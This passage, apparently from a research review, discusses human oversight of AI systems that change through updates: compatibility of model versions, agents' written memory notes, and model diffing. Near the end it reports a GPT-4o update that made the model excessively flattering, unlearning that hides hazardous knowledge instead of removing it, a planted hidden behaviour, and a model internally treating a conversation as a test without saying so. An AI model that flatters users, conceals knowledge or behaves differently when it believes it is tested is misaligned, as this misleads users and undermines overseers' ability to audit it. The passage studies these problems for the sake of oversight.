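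All these comparisons use tables whose columns hold separate measurements. A loan officer can read a tree that tests income and tenure because she knows what both words mean. A doctor would learn nothing about a scan from a tree that tests whether pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.3, though the tree has the same form. Single samples of a sound recording are no more informative. Individual words do have meanings, but a rule about one word ignores how the rest of the sentence can change its meaning.

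A neural network could first turn the picture into named attributes, such as "beard" or "earrings", for a tree to use. The tree would be readable, but the network supplying its inputs would not be. Basci and colleagues' programs for inferring attributes missed every man's earrings, so even a clear rule about earrings would have failed.

### A test with readers

Researchers could make a better comparison by running Dynamic Model Trees, corrected single trees, full-sized forests and foundation models on the same data streams, with realistic delays before outcomes arrive. For each update, they would report accuracy, the share of decisions that changed and the length of the edit a person has to read. For tutoring software, they could repeat the five-year study, refitting the model every summer, and count how many pupils get a different lesson.

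Researchers would then need to test whether people can use the results. They could show one group of loan officers the old and new versions of a tree, and give another group an outside explanation of how a forest changed. Both groups would say which of twenty applicants now get a different answer. The artificial loan streams would suit this test because researchers know the rules behind them and can choose when those rules change.

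If the officers with the trees did much better, a lender could weigh that benefit against the additional wrong decisions, but if they did no better, the lender would have little reason to accept those errors, even from a tree with very few splits.

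## Can people follow a system that keeps changing?

A loan officer who has used version 1 of a system for a year has learned not just its rules but also which of its answers she can accept at once and which she ought to check. Psychologists call this working idea of a system a mental model. An update can make her mental model wrong overnight, even if it makes the system more accurate.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose program predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

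### A more accurate partner and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues studied this problem with a game for paid online workers. Each worker inspected 150 objects, while an AI called Marvin recommended labelling each one "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned the worker nothing. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so practice couldn't make anyone better at spotting them. Workers could only learn when Marvin was wrong, because its errors followed a visible pattern, such as mislabelling every blue square.

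Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per recommendation.

At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For another, it narrowed, for instance from all blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new kinds of error. Bansal and colleagues call this a compatible update. For the last group, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

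The compatible update improved the team's results. After the incompatible one, the workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn the pattern. Their results stabilized as they learned it.

The pay-offs explain why the damage could be so large. The next table gives average earnings per round in cents, assuming none of the new errors in the last column fall on blue squares.

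| What the worker does | Old Marvin | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Checks all blue squares and accepts the rest | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Checks exactly the objects Marvin now gets wrong | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update, a worker who kept following the old pattern she had mastered would earn less than one who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation. An update could raise her earnings by at most 0.2 cents a round but could lower them by 3 cents. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate decisions with serious consequences. She would still have lost 1.2 cents a round with a penalty of 4 cents, so the high penalty made the loss larger but was not the only reason for it.

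The workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well. A loan officer has to wait years to find out, so she would probably take much longer to recover.

### How many right answers survive

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

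In the last column of the table, the old Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects and the new one is right on 65 of those 80, so C is 65/80, or 0.81. A score of 1 means the update breaks no right answers, so users can safely keep trusting the system wherever they were right to trust it before. A lower score won't necessarily hurt a particular user. If a loan officer herself always checks applicants with an income of 1, new errors on those applicants won't mislead her.

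The score C depends on why the lender's model changed, whereas the expected disagreement Δ was 0.25 whatever the reason. After the layoffs, version 1 is right about 30 of the 40 combinations of income and tenure and version 2 is right about all 40, so C is 30/30 = 1. If the layoffs never happened and version 2 came from mislabelled loans, version 1 is right about all 40 and version 2 about only 30, so C is 30/40 = 0.75. The applicant's refusal therefore counts as a broken answer only in the second case. Calculating C, unlike Δ, requires knowing who repays.

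After ordinary retraining, a model may get cases wrong that it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | Type of model | AUC before | AUC after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
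| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

One of the retrained mortality models kept only 40% of its predecessor's correct answers. This share, C, is strangely low, because it would equal the new version's accuracy if the two versions' successes were unrelated. Unless the new model was wrong about most patients, it must have done worse on patients its predecessor got right than on the others. Retraining on 25 times as much data is a bigger change than most updates, so a yearly refit may lose far fewer correct answers.

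Developers can penalise such breakages during retraining. Bansal and colleagues add a term called dissonance to the usual loss L:

L_c = L + λ_c × D, where D = L if the old version was right about the case and 0 otherwise.

With λ_c at 1, an error on a case that the old version got right is penalized twice as heavily as any other error. Raising λ_c at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. Another method that was tested trains the new version to imitate the old one everywhere, but this pushes it to copy the old mistakes too.

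Later work on image recognition has the same aim. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls the broken answers "negative flips" and counts them as a share of all cases. This share equals the old version's accuracy times (1 − C). If the old version was 90% accurate and C is 0.95, the update turns 4.5% of all answers from right to wrong.

The penalty can backfire under concept drift. If the lender retrains on loans from both before and after the layoffs, the penalty gives extra weight to the older ones because version 1 was right about them. Officers would find the new version easier to predict, but it would tend to keep approving people who now default.

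### Noticing that something has changed

Users can adjust to an update only if they know about it. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice one unaided. Each of the 252 participants did eight searches for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. For each search, a program randomly chose one of two face recognition models, which Microsoft had released in 2017 and 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

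Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. They detected 57% of the changes but recognised only 38% of the cases where the model had stayed the same. The number of possible matches was a large clue, since the older model returned 378 on average and the newer one 20. Participants relied instead on how accurate each search seemed, which also depended on the portrait.

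The newer model still helped them. They found 63% of the true matches on their screens with it and 56% with the older one, and about 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but their measure leaves out matches that never reached the screen. In their own test, the newer model retrieved 76% of all true matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying the rates for the two stages suggests that people found roughly 48% of all true matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one. A silent update can evidently help people a lot when they check every suggestion by eye and have no habits to unlearn.

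In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification website spent two weeks switching between the older and newer models, which were labelled. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older for 27 and both for 19. The users had to guess how the models differed, and their theories conflicted. Some thought the newer model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the older one took more of the face into account. One found the older model slower, although both took the same time.

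### When the reasons change

Announcing an update and showing the model's new reasons may not be enough to help users adjust. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested the effect of the reasons separately from that of the predictions. Participants judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous, using a model's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. The model then kept highlighting the same features for some participants, while for others it usually highlighted one or two different ones. Every group saw the same predictions for the remaining mushrooms.

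People could tell that the reasons had changed, but the change had no reliable effect on how often they followed the advice or how much they trusted the model. Most participants had hardly any mental model for the change to disrupt. For the first 15 mushrooms, the model kept repeating three simple patterns, such as predicting "poisonous" when the cap was smooth and the gills were close together. Only 98 of the 361 participants answered all three questions about these patterns correctly.

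Among those 98, people who perceived a bigger change in the reasons tended to think the model had become more accurate. They had no evidence for this, because nobody told them which predictions were right.

Wang and Yin repeated the experiment with loans, a subject most people have opinions about. Some participants saw the model switch from features people consider relevant, such as income and credit score, to ones they consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan. Others saw the reverse. Stated trust and satisfaction rose when the model's reasons moved closer to common sense and fell when they moved away from it. Again, the switch had no reliable effect on how often people took the model's advice.

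A lender that asks its officers whether they trust version 2 could therefore get an answer that doesn't predict what they will do. If the new version gave weight to the month of the application, the officers might complain about it but still approve the same loans.

### Showing people where the versions differ

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) comes closer to the task of a person who must accept or reject an update. In the experiment, 280 people trained a game-playing agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and corrected its moves. A program then chose a replacement from a set of agents trained in advance, picking the one that agreed best with the corrections. The researchers warned participants that the replacement could be worse overall.

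One group received only a notice, and their new agent took over automatically. The other groups watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose between them. They saw the board on which they had made their corrections, a random board, or the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

When the update was harmful overall, 72.7% of choices were correct in the group that saw the most revealing board, compared with 42.0% in the group that saw the familiar board. The familiar-board group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on that particular board, and its members felt they could see more clearly how their corrections had changed the agent. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations overall, so asking people which display they liked would not have identified the one that led to more correct choices.

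This is the best evidence so far that the right comparison helps people catch a bad update. It supports the side-by-side approval described earlier, but the lender would find the right comparison harder to choose. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board because they knew each agent's score on every board. The lender can show a reviewer the applications on which its two versions disagree, but it can't yet tell which of those disagreements will be most costly.

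Even with the most revealing board, people wrongly accepted or rejected in more than a quarter of the harmful cases. The participants were amateurs who spent about 25 minutes on a game, choosing between agents that had finished learning.

### Engineers reading a learning system

Professional operators might do better with more detailed explanations. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, tested a dashboard called XRL-DINE on 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. The dashboard explains a program that manages a simulated website by adding or removing servers and showing visitors more or less optional content. The program learns from rewards for user satisfaction, revenue and low running costs.

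The dashboard separates these goals. For each one, a separate part of the program estimates the long-run reward from every possible action. The program adds up the estimates and usually takes the action with the highest total. To make the contributions comparable, the dashboard subtracts each goal's lowest estimate from its others, so that the worst action for that goal gets zero. With invented numbers, one decision might look like this:

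| Goal | Add a server | Do nothing | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Revenue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Running costs | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 5 |

An engineer can see that the program does nothing because of running costs, since without them adding a server would score higher, by 9 to 6. If she thinks the website should have added one, she knows which reward to adjust. The dashboard also marks moments when the program's choice of action was uncertain.

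The engineers answered eight multiple-choice questions about why the website was in a certain state, why the program had chosen one action over another, and which goals it was pursuing. They got 76% right, compared with 21% for random guessing, and averaged 77 seconds per question. Scores on individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%. A third of the engineers answered every question correctly, though more than a quarter reported difficulty using the dashboard.

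Metzger and colleagues did not include a group without the dashboard because they thought such a group could only guess. Their study therefore does not show whether the engineers would have done as well with something simpler, such as a log of actions and rewards. The score may also overstate how well the dashboard works, because another 23 people did not finish the questionnaire. Only 22 of the 54 who finished had answered all the preliminary questions about the instructions correctly, and those 22 scored 82%.

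More importantly for an adaptive system, the engineers saw 21 consecutive moments from after the program had settled on a strategy, so they explained its decisions but never had to explain why it had started to decide differently. The dashboard also works only with learners that estimate the value of each action, and can't explain those that adjust their strategy directly. According to Metzger and colleagues, learners that adjust their strategy directly cope with drift naturally, while those that estimate values have to be made to explore again when conditions change.

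Gajcin and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations have improved people's understanding of reinforcement learning agents in controlled studies, but those studies also used simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Supervising systems that stay the same

Far more experiments have tested how people use fixed systems than changing ones. Experiments on fixed systems can't show whether people keep up with updates, but if people supervise a fixed system badly, there is little reason to expect them to do better when it changes.

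Over-reliance, or following wrong advice, is a common failing that readable models don't necessarily prevent. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had more to take in.

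People's experience of a system's accuracy seems to affect their trust more than the style of its explanations does. In *It Seems Smart but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model. They trusted the more accurate model more, and their stated trust in it grew over time. Human-like explanations had no general effect, although they raised trust in the accurate model. Growing trust is reassuring if a model stays accurate, but it could delay an officer's reaction when an update changes which cases the model gets wrong.

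*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better when people were more skilled at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was more skilled. So if an update makes a model more accurate than its overseer, and she keeps overruling it as often as before, her oversight could start to make the results worse.

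Human oversight is meant to catch unfair decisions as well as improve average accuracy, but recent results on fairness are discouraging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Wilson and colleagues found much the same in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), where 528 people screened job applicants. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without biased advice, but when the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

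### Green's criticism and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people can't do what most of the policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before going ahead.

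Defenders of oversight can reply that most overseers lack training, authority or time. Training could plausibly help, but the professionals in the European study already had experience of the work, and it didn't protect them. They would have needed practice in finding the system's particular errors. That practice goes out of date as an adaptive system changes, so the training would have to be revised with each update.

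A human overseer's authority matters more when the model changes. An officer who can overrule single decisions but can't reject a new version of the model has to correct the same fault in every application it affects. If she can reject the version, she only has to recognise the fault once.

A tool that shows where two versions of a system disagree can also save time. Suppose an officer receives 100 applications a day, spread evenly over the forty combinations, and needs four minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 400 minutes. Checking only the 25 or so on which versions 1 and 2 disagree takes about 100 minutes, but she would then miss any error that both versions make.

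These replies don't refute Green, because he asks for evidence of what would work and they only make claims about it. But nearly all the evidence against oversight comes from people judging one case after another. Approving an update is a different task, because a reviewer can spend time on a few well-chosen comparisons. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that people can do this tolerably well, but only with the right display. The AI Act's oversight duties don't specify which display an overseer should get.

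### Following overseers through several updates

No published experiment seems to have followed professional overseers through several real updates of a system they use at work and compared those who received explanations of each change with those who didn't. Short experiments can't replace such a study. In Bansal and colleagues' game, an incompatible update could cause errors on 15 of every 100 objects, and the worker learned of each error immediately. But if an update introduces errors into 1% of a lending system's answers, an officer who decides 20 applications a day will see about one of these errors a week, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

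Such a study could recruit loan officers from many branches and run for a year, with an update every two months. At each update, some officers would get no notice, some only a notice that the model had changed, some the edited rules or changed importance scores, and some a set of applications that get different decisions from the old and new versions. Each officer would stay in the same group throughout, so that the researchers could see whether people begin to ignore the notices by the fourth or fifth update. At least one update should make the model worse for some applicants. One notice should also be sent when nothing has changed, because participants in Mohanty and colleagues' study often saw changes that hadn't happened.

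*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a cycle that would suit these measurements. A user decides alone, sees the AI's advice and may revise the decision, then learns whether it was right and rates her trust from 0 to 10. The study would have to wait a realistic time before revealing outcomes. The initial and revised decisions would still show how often each officer gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and how many weeks after an update she kept trusting the system in cases it no longer got right.

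The lender couldn't ethically test a harmful update on people who need loans. But if it has kept earlier versions of the system, it could run them on old applications whose outcomes it knows and mix these cases into the officers' ordinary work, without letting the officers' answers affect anyone.

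## Language models that learn in use

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and an agent is a program that lets such a model take actions, such as opening files or paying bills. An agent can adapt in two ways: developers can train the model's weights further, which is called fine-tuning, or the agent can write notes about its work and read them before later tasks. In the second case the weights stay fixed, like those of the tabular foundation model with a thousand loans in its memory, but the agent's behaviour changes as its notes change.

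Written notes look like a good answer to update opacity because they resemble a growing rule set in ordinary language, and anyone can see which line is new. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the advantages of adapting through text that people can read it, the agent can use new knowledge at once, and several models can share it.

### A playbook of numbered notes

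Their method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short notes and gives the same language model three jobs:

1. As the Generator, the model attempts a task with the playbook in front of it and marks which notes helped and which misled it.
2. As the Reflector, it reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages, and draws lessons from it.
3. As the Curator, it turns the lessons into a few new notes. Each note has an identifier and two counters, for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful.
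4. An ordinary program adds the new notes and updates the counters, leaving the other notes as they were.
5. From time to time, the program looks for notes with nearly the same meaning and removes the duplicates.

The fourth step prevents what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites its whole memory each time. They tested the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday tasks in applications such as email. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no memory.

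ACE did much better. The table shows its results with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, on AppWorld and two financial tests. In FiNER, the model must label items in company reports correctly, choosing from 139 labels, and in Formula it must do calculations.

| | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Playbook written beforehand, right answers available | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
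| Playbook written beforehand, no right answers | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Playbook updated during the test, no right answers | 59.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

(The AppWorld figures average four completion rates, and in the last row the AppWorld playbook had a head start from training tasks.)

On AppWorld the agent hardly needs the right answers, because it can learn from whether its programs crash. On FiNER a wrong label produces no such error, and the model did worse with a playbook it kept updating without right answers than with no playbook at all. Zhang and colleagues say that misleading signals can pollute the notes in such cases. An agent that pays invoices is somewhere in between, since some mistaken payments are rejected at once and other mistakes go unnoticed for weeks, until a supplier complains.

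### One note about dates

Say the lender has an agent that pays each supplier 30 days after the date on the invoice. A Spanish printing company sends an invoice dated 03/04/2026. The agent reads this as March 4 and schedules payment for April 3, and the bookkeeper rejects the payment as a month early. The Reflector finds an earlier invoice from the same company, dated 27/02/2026, which can only mean February 27. The Curator adds note 12: "Dates on these invoices are day-first." The next time, the agent reads 03/04/2026 as April 3 and schedules payment for May 3.

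Note 12 shows what changed, and the record of the rejected payment shows why. The lender could never explain a change in its credit model this well. The lender can also check the explanation by deleting the note and running the invoice again a few times. If the agent mostly goes back to March 4, the note was responsible. Deleting the note also undoes the lesson, unless the agent has repeated it in another note.

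It is unclear which invoices "these" refers to in note 12. If an American supplier writes its dates month-first, an agent that applies the note to its invoices would get a wrong but possible date on 132 days of the year, so about a third of those invoices would go wrong without any sign of trouble. On another 221 days the mistake would probably be noticed, because the agent would read a number above 12 as the month. On the remaining 12 days, such as 05/05, both readings agree.

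After one of those failures, the agent might add "Dates on these invoices are month-first", leaving two notes that contradict each other. Because they differ by a single word, the program that removes duplicates could treat one as a copy of the other and delete it. If the printer changes its invoicing software, note 12 becomes wrong for the supplier it came from, which is ordinary concept drift.

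A person who reads note 12 knows what the agent was told but has to guess what the agent will do with it, because what "these invoices" covers depends on a language model that nobody can read. In the lender's rule list, by contrast, a few lines of code determine whom rule 3 covers.

### When notes do harm

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, counted how often notes make an agent fail. They took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without notes, and examined 355 cases in which it failed with notes. A stronger language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and sorted the causes. The invoice examples are invented.

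| Cause of the failure | Cases | What it would look like with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 | A note says the printer writes dates month-first |
| The note was right, but for other situations | 41 | The agent reads an American date day-first |
| The agent misused a valid note | 45 | It reads the date correctly, then types it into a form that expects the month first |
| The agent followed one note and missed a better one | 28 | It follows a general note, although there is one about this supplier |
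| No visible link to the notes | 171 | It pays the wrong account |

In 184 cases (52%), following a note led the agent to fail. In one real example from a simulated household, the task was to examine an object under a lamp. According to a note, the task was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp, but the record of the run that produced the note contradicts this.

Notes like this arise because the agent usually learns only whether a run succeeded or failed, and has to guess which of its many actions caused the result. Lee and colleagues therefore built WikiTrace, which links every note to a summary of its source run and to the full record. The agent can open both, and its instructions encourage this when a note is vague, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another.

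WikiTrace raised the agent's average score on eight sets of tasks from 79.5 without notes to 90.2. The agent scored 87.0 with the same notes without the links, and between 80.3 and 81.7 with three earlier memory methods. On tasks it normally solved, the agent failed 4.5% of the time with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the unlinked notes. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without notes, it failed 9.7% of the time, so an agent's failure after learning something new may just reflect chance variation between runs.

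The links would also help a human reader, who could follow note 12 to its source run and see that it came from a Spanish printer. But in the experiment, the agent wrote each note once and could not change it. The experiment doesn't show how well a memory works after months of additions.

### Notes without influence

The content of the notes may also make no difference to what the agent does, which would be worse for anyone who relies on reading them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by altering the memories of agents built on 13 language models. Some memories were raw records of past successes, and others were condensed lessons like note 12. The researchers emptied the memories, scrambled them or replaced them with irrelevant material. They also tried replacing the lessons with strings of symbols such as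 "%$#&".

On most tasks, tampering with the raw records hurt performance badly, while tampering with the lessons made little difference. The raw records might have masked the effect of the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a method that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons made the agent worse at all four kinds of web task, but it did about as well with irrelevant lessons or symbols as with the real lessons. Someone who read the stored lessons to learn why the agent had improved would have found a convincing but false explanation.

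The main tests used older models such as GPT-4o, but the pattern also appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons: many lessons are too vague to act on, the models give most weight to what has just happened in the current task, and the models' existing knowledge is enough for some tasks.

Lessons can still affect individual tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured mostly success rates, which can stay level if a lesson makes one task succeed and another fail. They also found tasks that failed only because of the lessons. Among such failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping sites, 45% came from distraction, 32% from outdated assumptions about the page and 23% from jumping to conclusions. Together with Lee and colleagues' results, this suggests that a given note may have no effect in most runs but decide the outcome in a few, and that its wording won't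 show which runs those are.

Asking the agent what it remembers doesn't show how it will act, either. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) separately tests whether an assistant can recall a user's preference and whether it acts on that preference. In one example, the assistant remembers a pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Similarly, the lender's agent might correctly answer that the printer writes dates day-first but still schedule the payment for April 3. A test of note 12 therefore has to give the agent invoices to process.

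### How much can people review?

An agent that handles 200 invoices a day and writes three notes on each, the most WikiTrace allows, would produce 600 notes a day. Reading them at a minute each would take ten hours. Reading the whole memory instead may be no quicker. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE whose written contexts run from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. The longest would be roughly 65,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read, and a reviewer would also have to notice contradictions between lines 80 pages apart.

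Still, a person doesn't need to read every note. The lender could let the agent write freely into a draft, use only approved notes for live payments, as in a staged release, and send a reviewer just the notes that could do real damage:

- notes that affect how much the lender pays, when or to whom
- notes that don't name the supplier or situation they apply to
- notes that contradict existing ones
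- any update that deletes a large part of the memory.

The last check would have caught the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122. The second check would have sent note 12 back for the words "from the Spanish printer".

For everything else, the lender can test the day's notes together by running the agent with and without them on 100 old invoices with known answers. If the agent fails on about 10% of tasks it can normally do, as in Lee and colleagues' reruns, it will get about ten of the 100 invoices wrong even without the new notes, and seven or thirteen errors would not be unusual. The lender would therefore have to repeat the test many times to detect a batch of notes that caused three more errors.

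The lender should also repeat the test when its language model supplier releases a new version, even if no note has changed. *Meta Context Engineering* reports that performance drops when written contexts are moved from a strong model to a weaker one, although its own method reduces the drop. The same words can evidently have different effects in another model, and a log of the notes would not show that difference.

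*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that textual memories may become stale, redundant or inconsistent and that large ones are hard to audit. Its method stores experience as program code tied to particular objects. For the lender, this would mean replacing note 12 with a few lines of code that read the printer's dates. Those lines would be a fully rule-based component. They would give the same result every time, and the lender could check them on all 365 dates in a second. Many lessons, such as "this supplier gets impatient in December", can't be written as code, but lessons stored as code no longer depend on how a language model interprets them.

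### Changes inside the weights

Further training leaves no notes to read, and removing what a model learned from it is harder than deleting a note. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

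Researchers use model diffing to find out what training has changed in a model. The method compares the internal activity of two versions. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), this may be easier than fully understanding either version, because fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training and so should change the model much less. Muschalik and colleagues made the same argument for explaining only the difference between versions of a small model.

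A common tool is the crosscoder:

1. Researchers run both versions on the same texts and record the numbers that each produces internally.
2. They train another program, the crosscoder, to rebuild both sets of numbers from one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern that tends to appear with a certain kind of content, such as dates. It has one direction, a list of numbers, for each version.
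3. For every feature, they compare the lengths of the two directions: r = new length / (old length + new length). An r near 0.5 suggests that both versions have the feature, near 1 that only the new one has it, and near 0 that training has removed it.
4. They read the texts that activate the features with an unusual r, to work out what each one represents.

If the lender fine-tuned the model behind its customer chat, the result might include these three features (the numbers are invented):

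| Texts that activate the feature | Old length | New length | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Praise for the customer | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Doubts about a figure the customer has given | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The last two rows would worry a reviewer, since the chat may have learned to flatter customers and stopped questioning their figures. Something similar happened on a large scale in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that diffing could have flagged the problem before the update was released. This claim is hypothetical and concerns one well-known failure, and a fair test would also have to count false alarms on updates that were fine.

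*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) finds that comparing lengths is noisy and gives false alarms, since many features that seem to belong to one version represent concepts that both share. The paper's alternative models the difference between the two versions' computations directly, so that every feature it finds corresponds to a change from fine-tuning. This method can only compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, whereas a crosscoder can also compare unrelated models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) finds that the usual crosscoders can also miss changes, because they aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle effects of narrow fine-tuning, which is probably the kind a lender would do.

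Shone and Dunlap avoid the extra program and compare the versions neuron by neuron. Neurons are the network's own units, so there is no separate list of features to get wrong. In their tests, the comparison helped an auditor find a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in the models. But the auditor had to discover what training had put into the model, which is easier than explaining why a particular customer now gets a different answer.

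### Tracking a single trait

If the lender already suspects flattery, it can measure that directly with a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can find one from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. It compares the model's internal activity in two groups of answers, with and without the trait, and subtracts the averages:

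v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

A real model has thousands of these internal numbers at each layer. With only two, the calculation could look like this:

| | Internal numbers | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers, average | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Flattering answers, average | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Old version on ordinary questions | (1, 1.5) | 1.8 |
| New version on the same questions | (2, 3) | 3.6 |

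Here v is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), with length 5, and the position of a point (a, b) along it is (3a + 4b)/5. The old version is 8% of the way from plain to flattering, and the new one is 44%. The lender could repeat the measurement during training and stop when the position starts to rise. It could also subtract part of v from the running model's activity, which suppresses the trait without retraining.

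The measurement takes little compute and is easy to chart, but it covers only the traits that someone has thought of. If training had moved the new version to (5, −1.5), its position along v would still be 1.8 and the chart would be flat, although the internal numbers had changed much more. Ferrario and Hatherley's profile of measured properties has the same limitation. A crosscoder can find changes that nobody suspected, so it makes sense to run one first and then track whatever looks worrying. Neither the crosscoder nor the measurement along v shows which training examples caused the change.

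### From mechanisms to plain language

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent years trying to break neural networks down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the company's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Anthropic also points to newer tools that translate a model's inner workings into plain language, making unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

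One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. As this ability grows, an agent's notes and written reasoning may explain less of what it does, even if people review them carefully.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the translation tools. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool showed that the model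 sometimes internally represented a conversation as a test when its output did not mention one. Other methods supported the finding.

The training rewards good reconstruction, not truth or clarity, so in principle the two copies could settle on descriptions that work well between them but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in all three models they tested. Automated auditors were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the tool, sometimes without seeing the model's training data.

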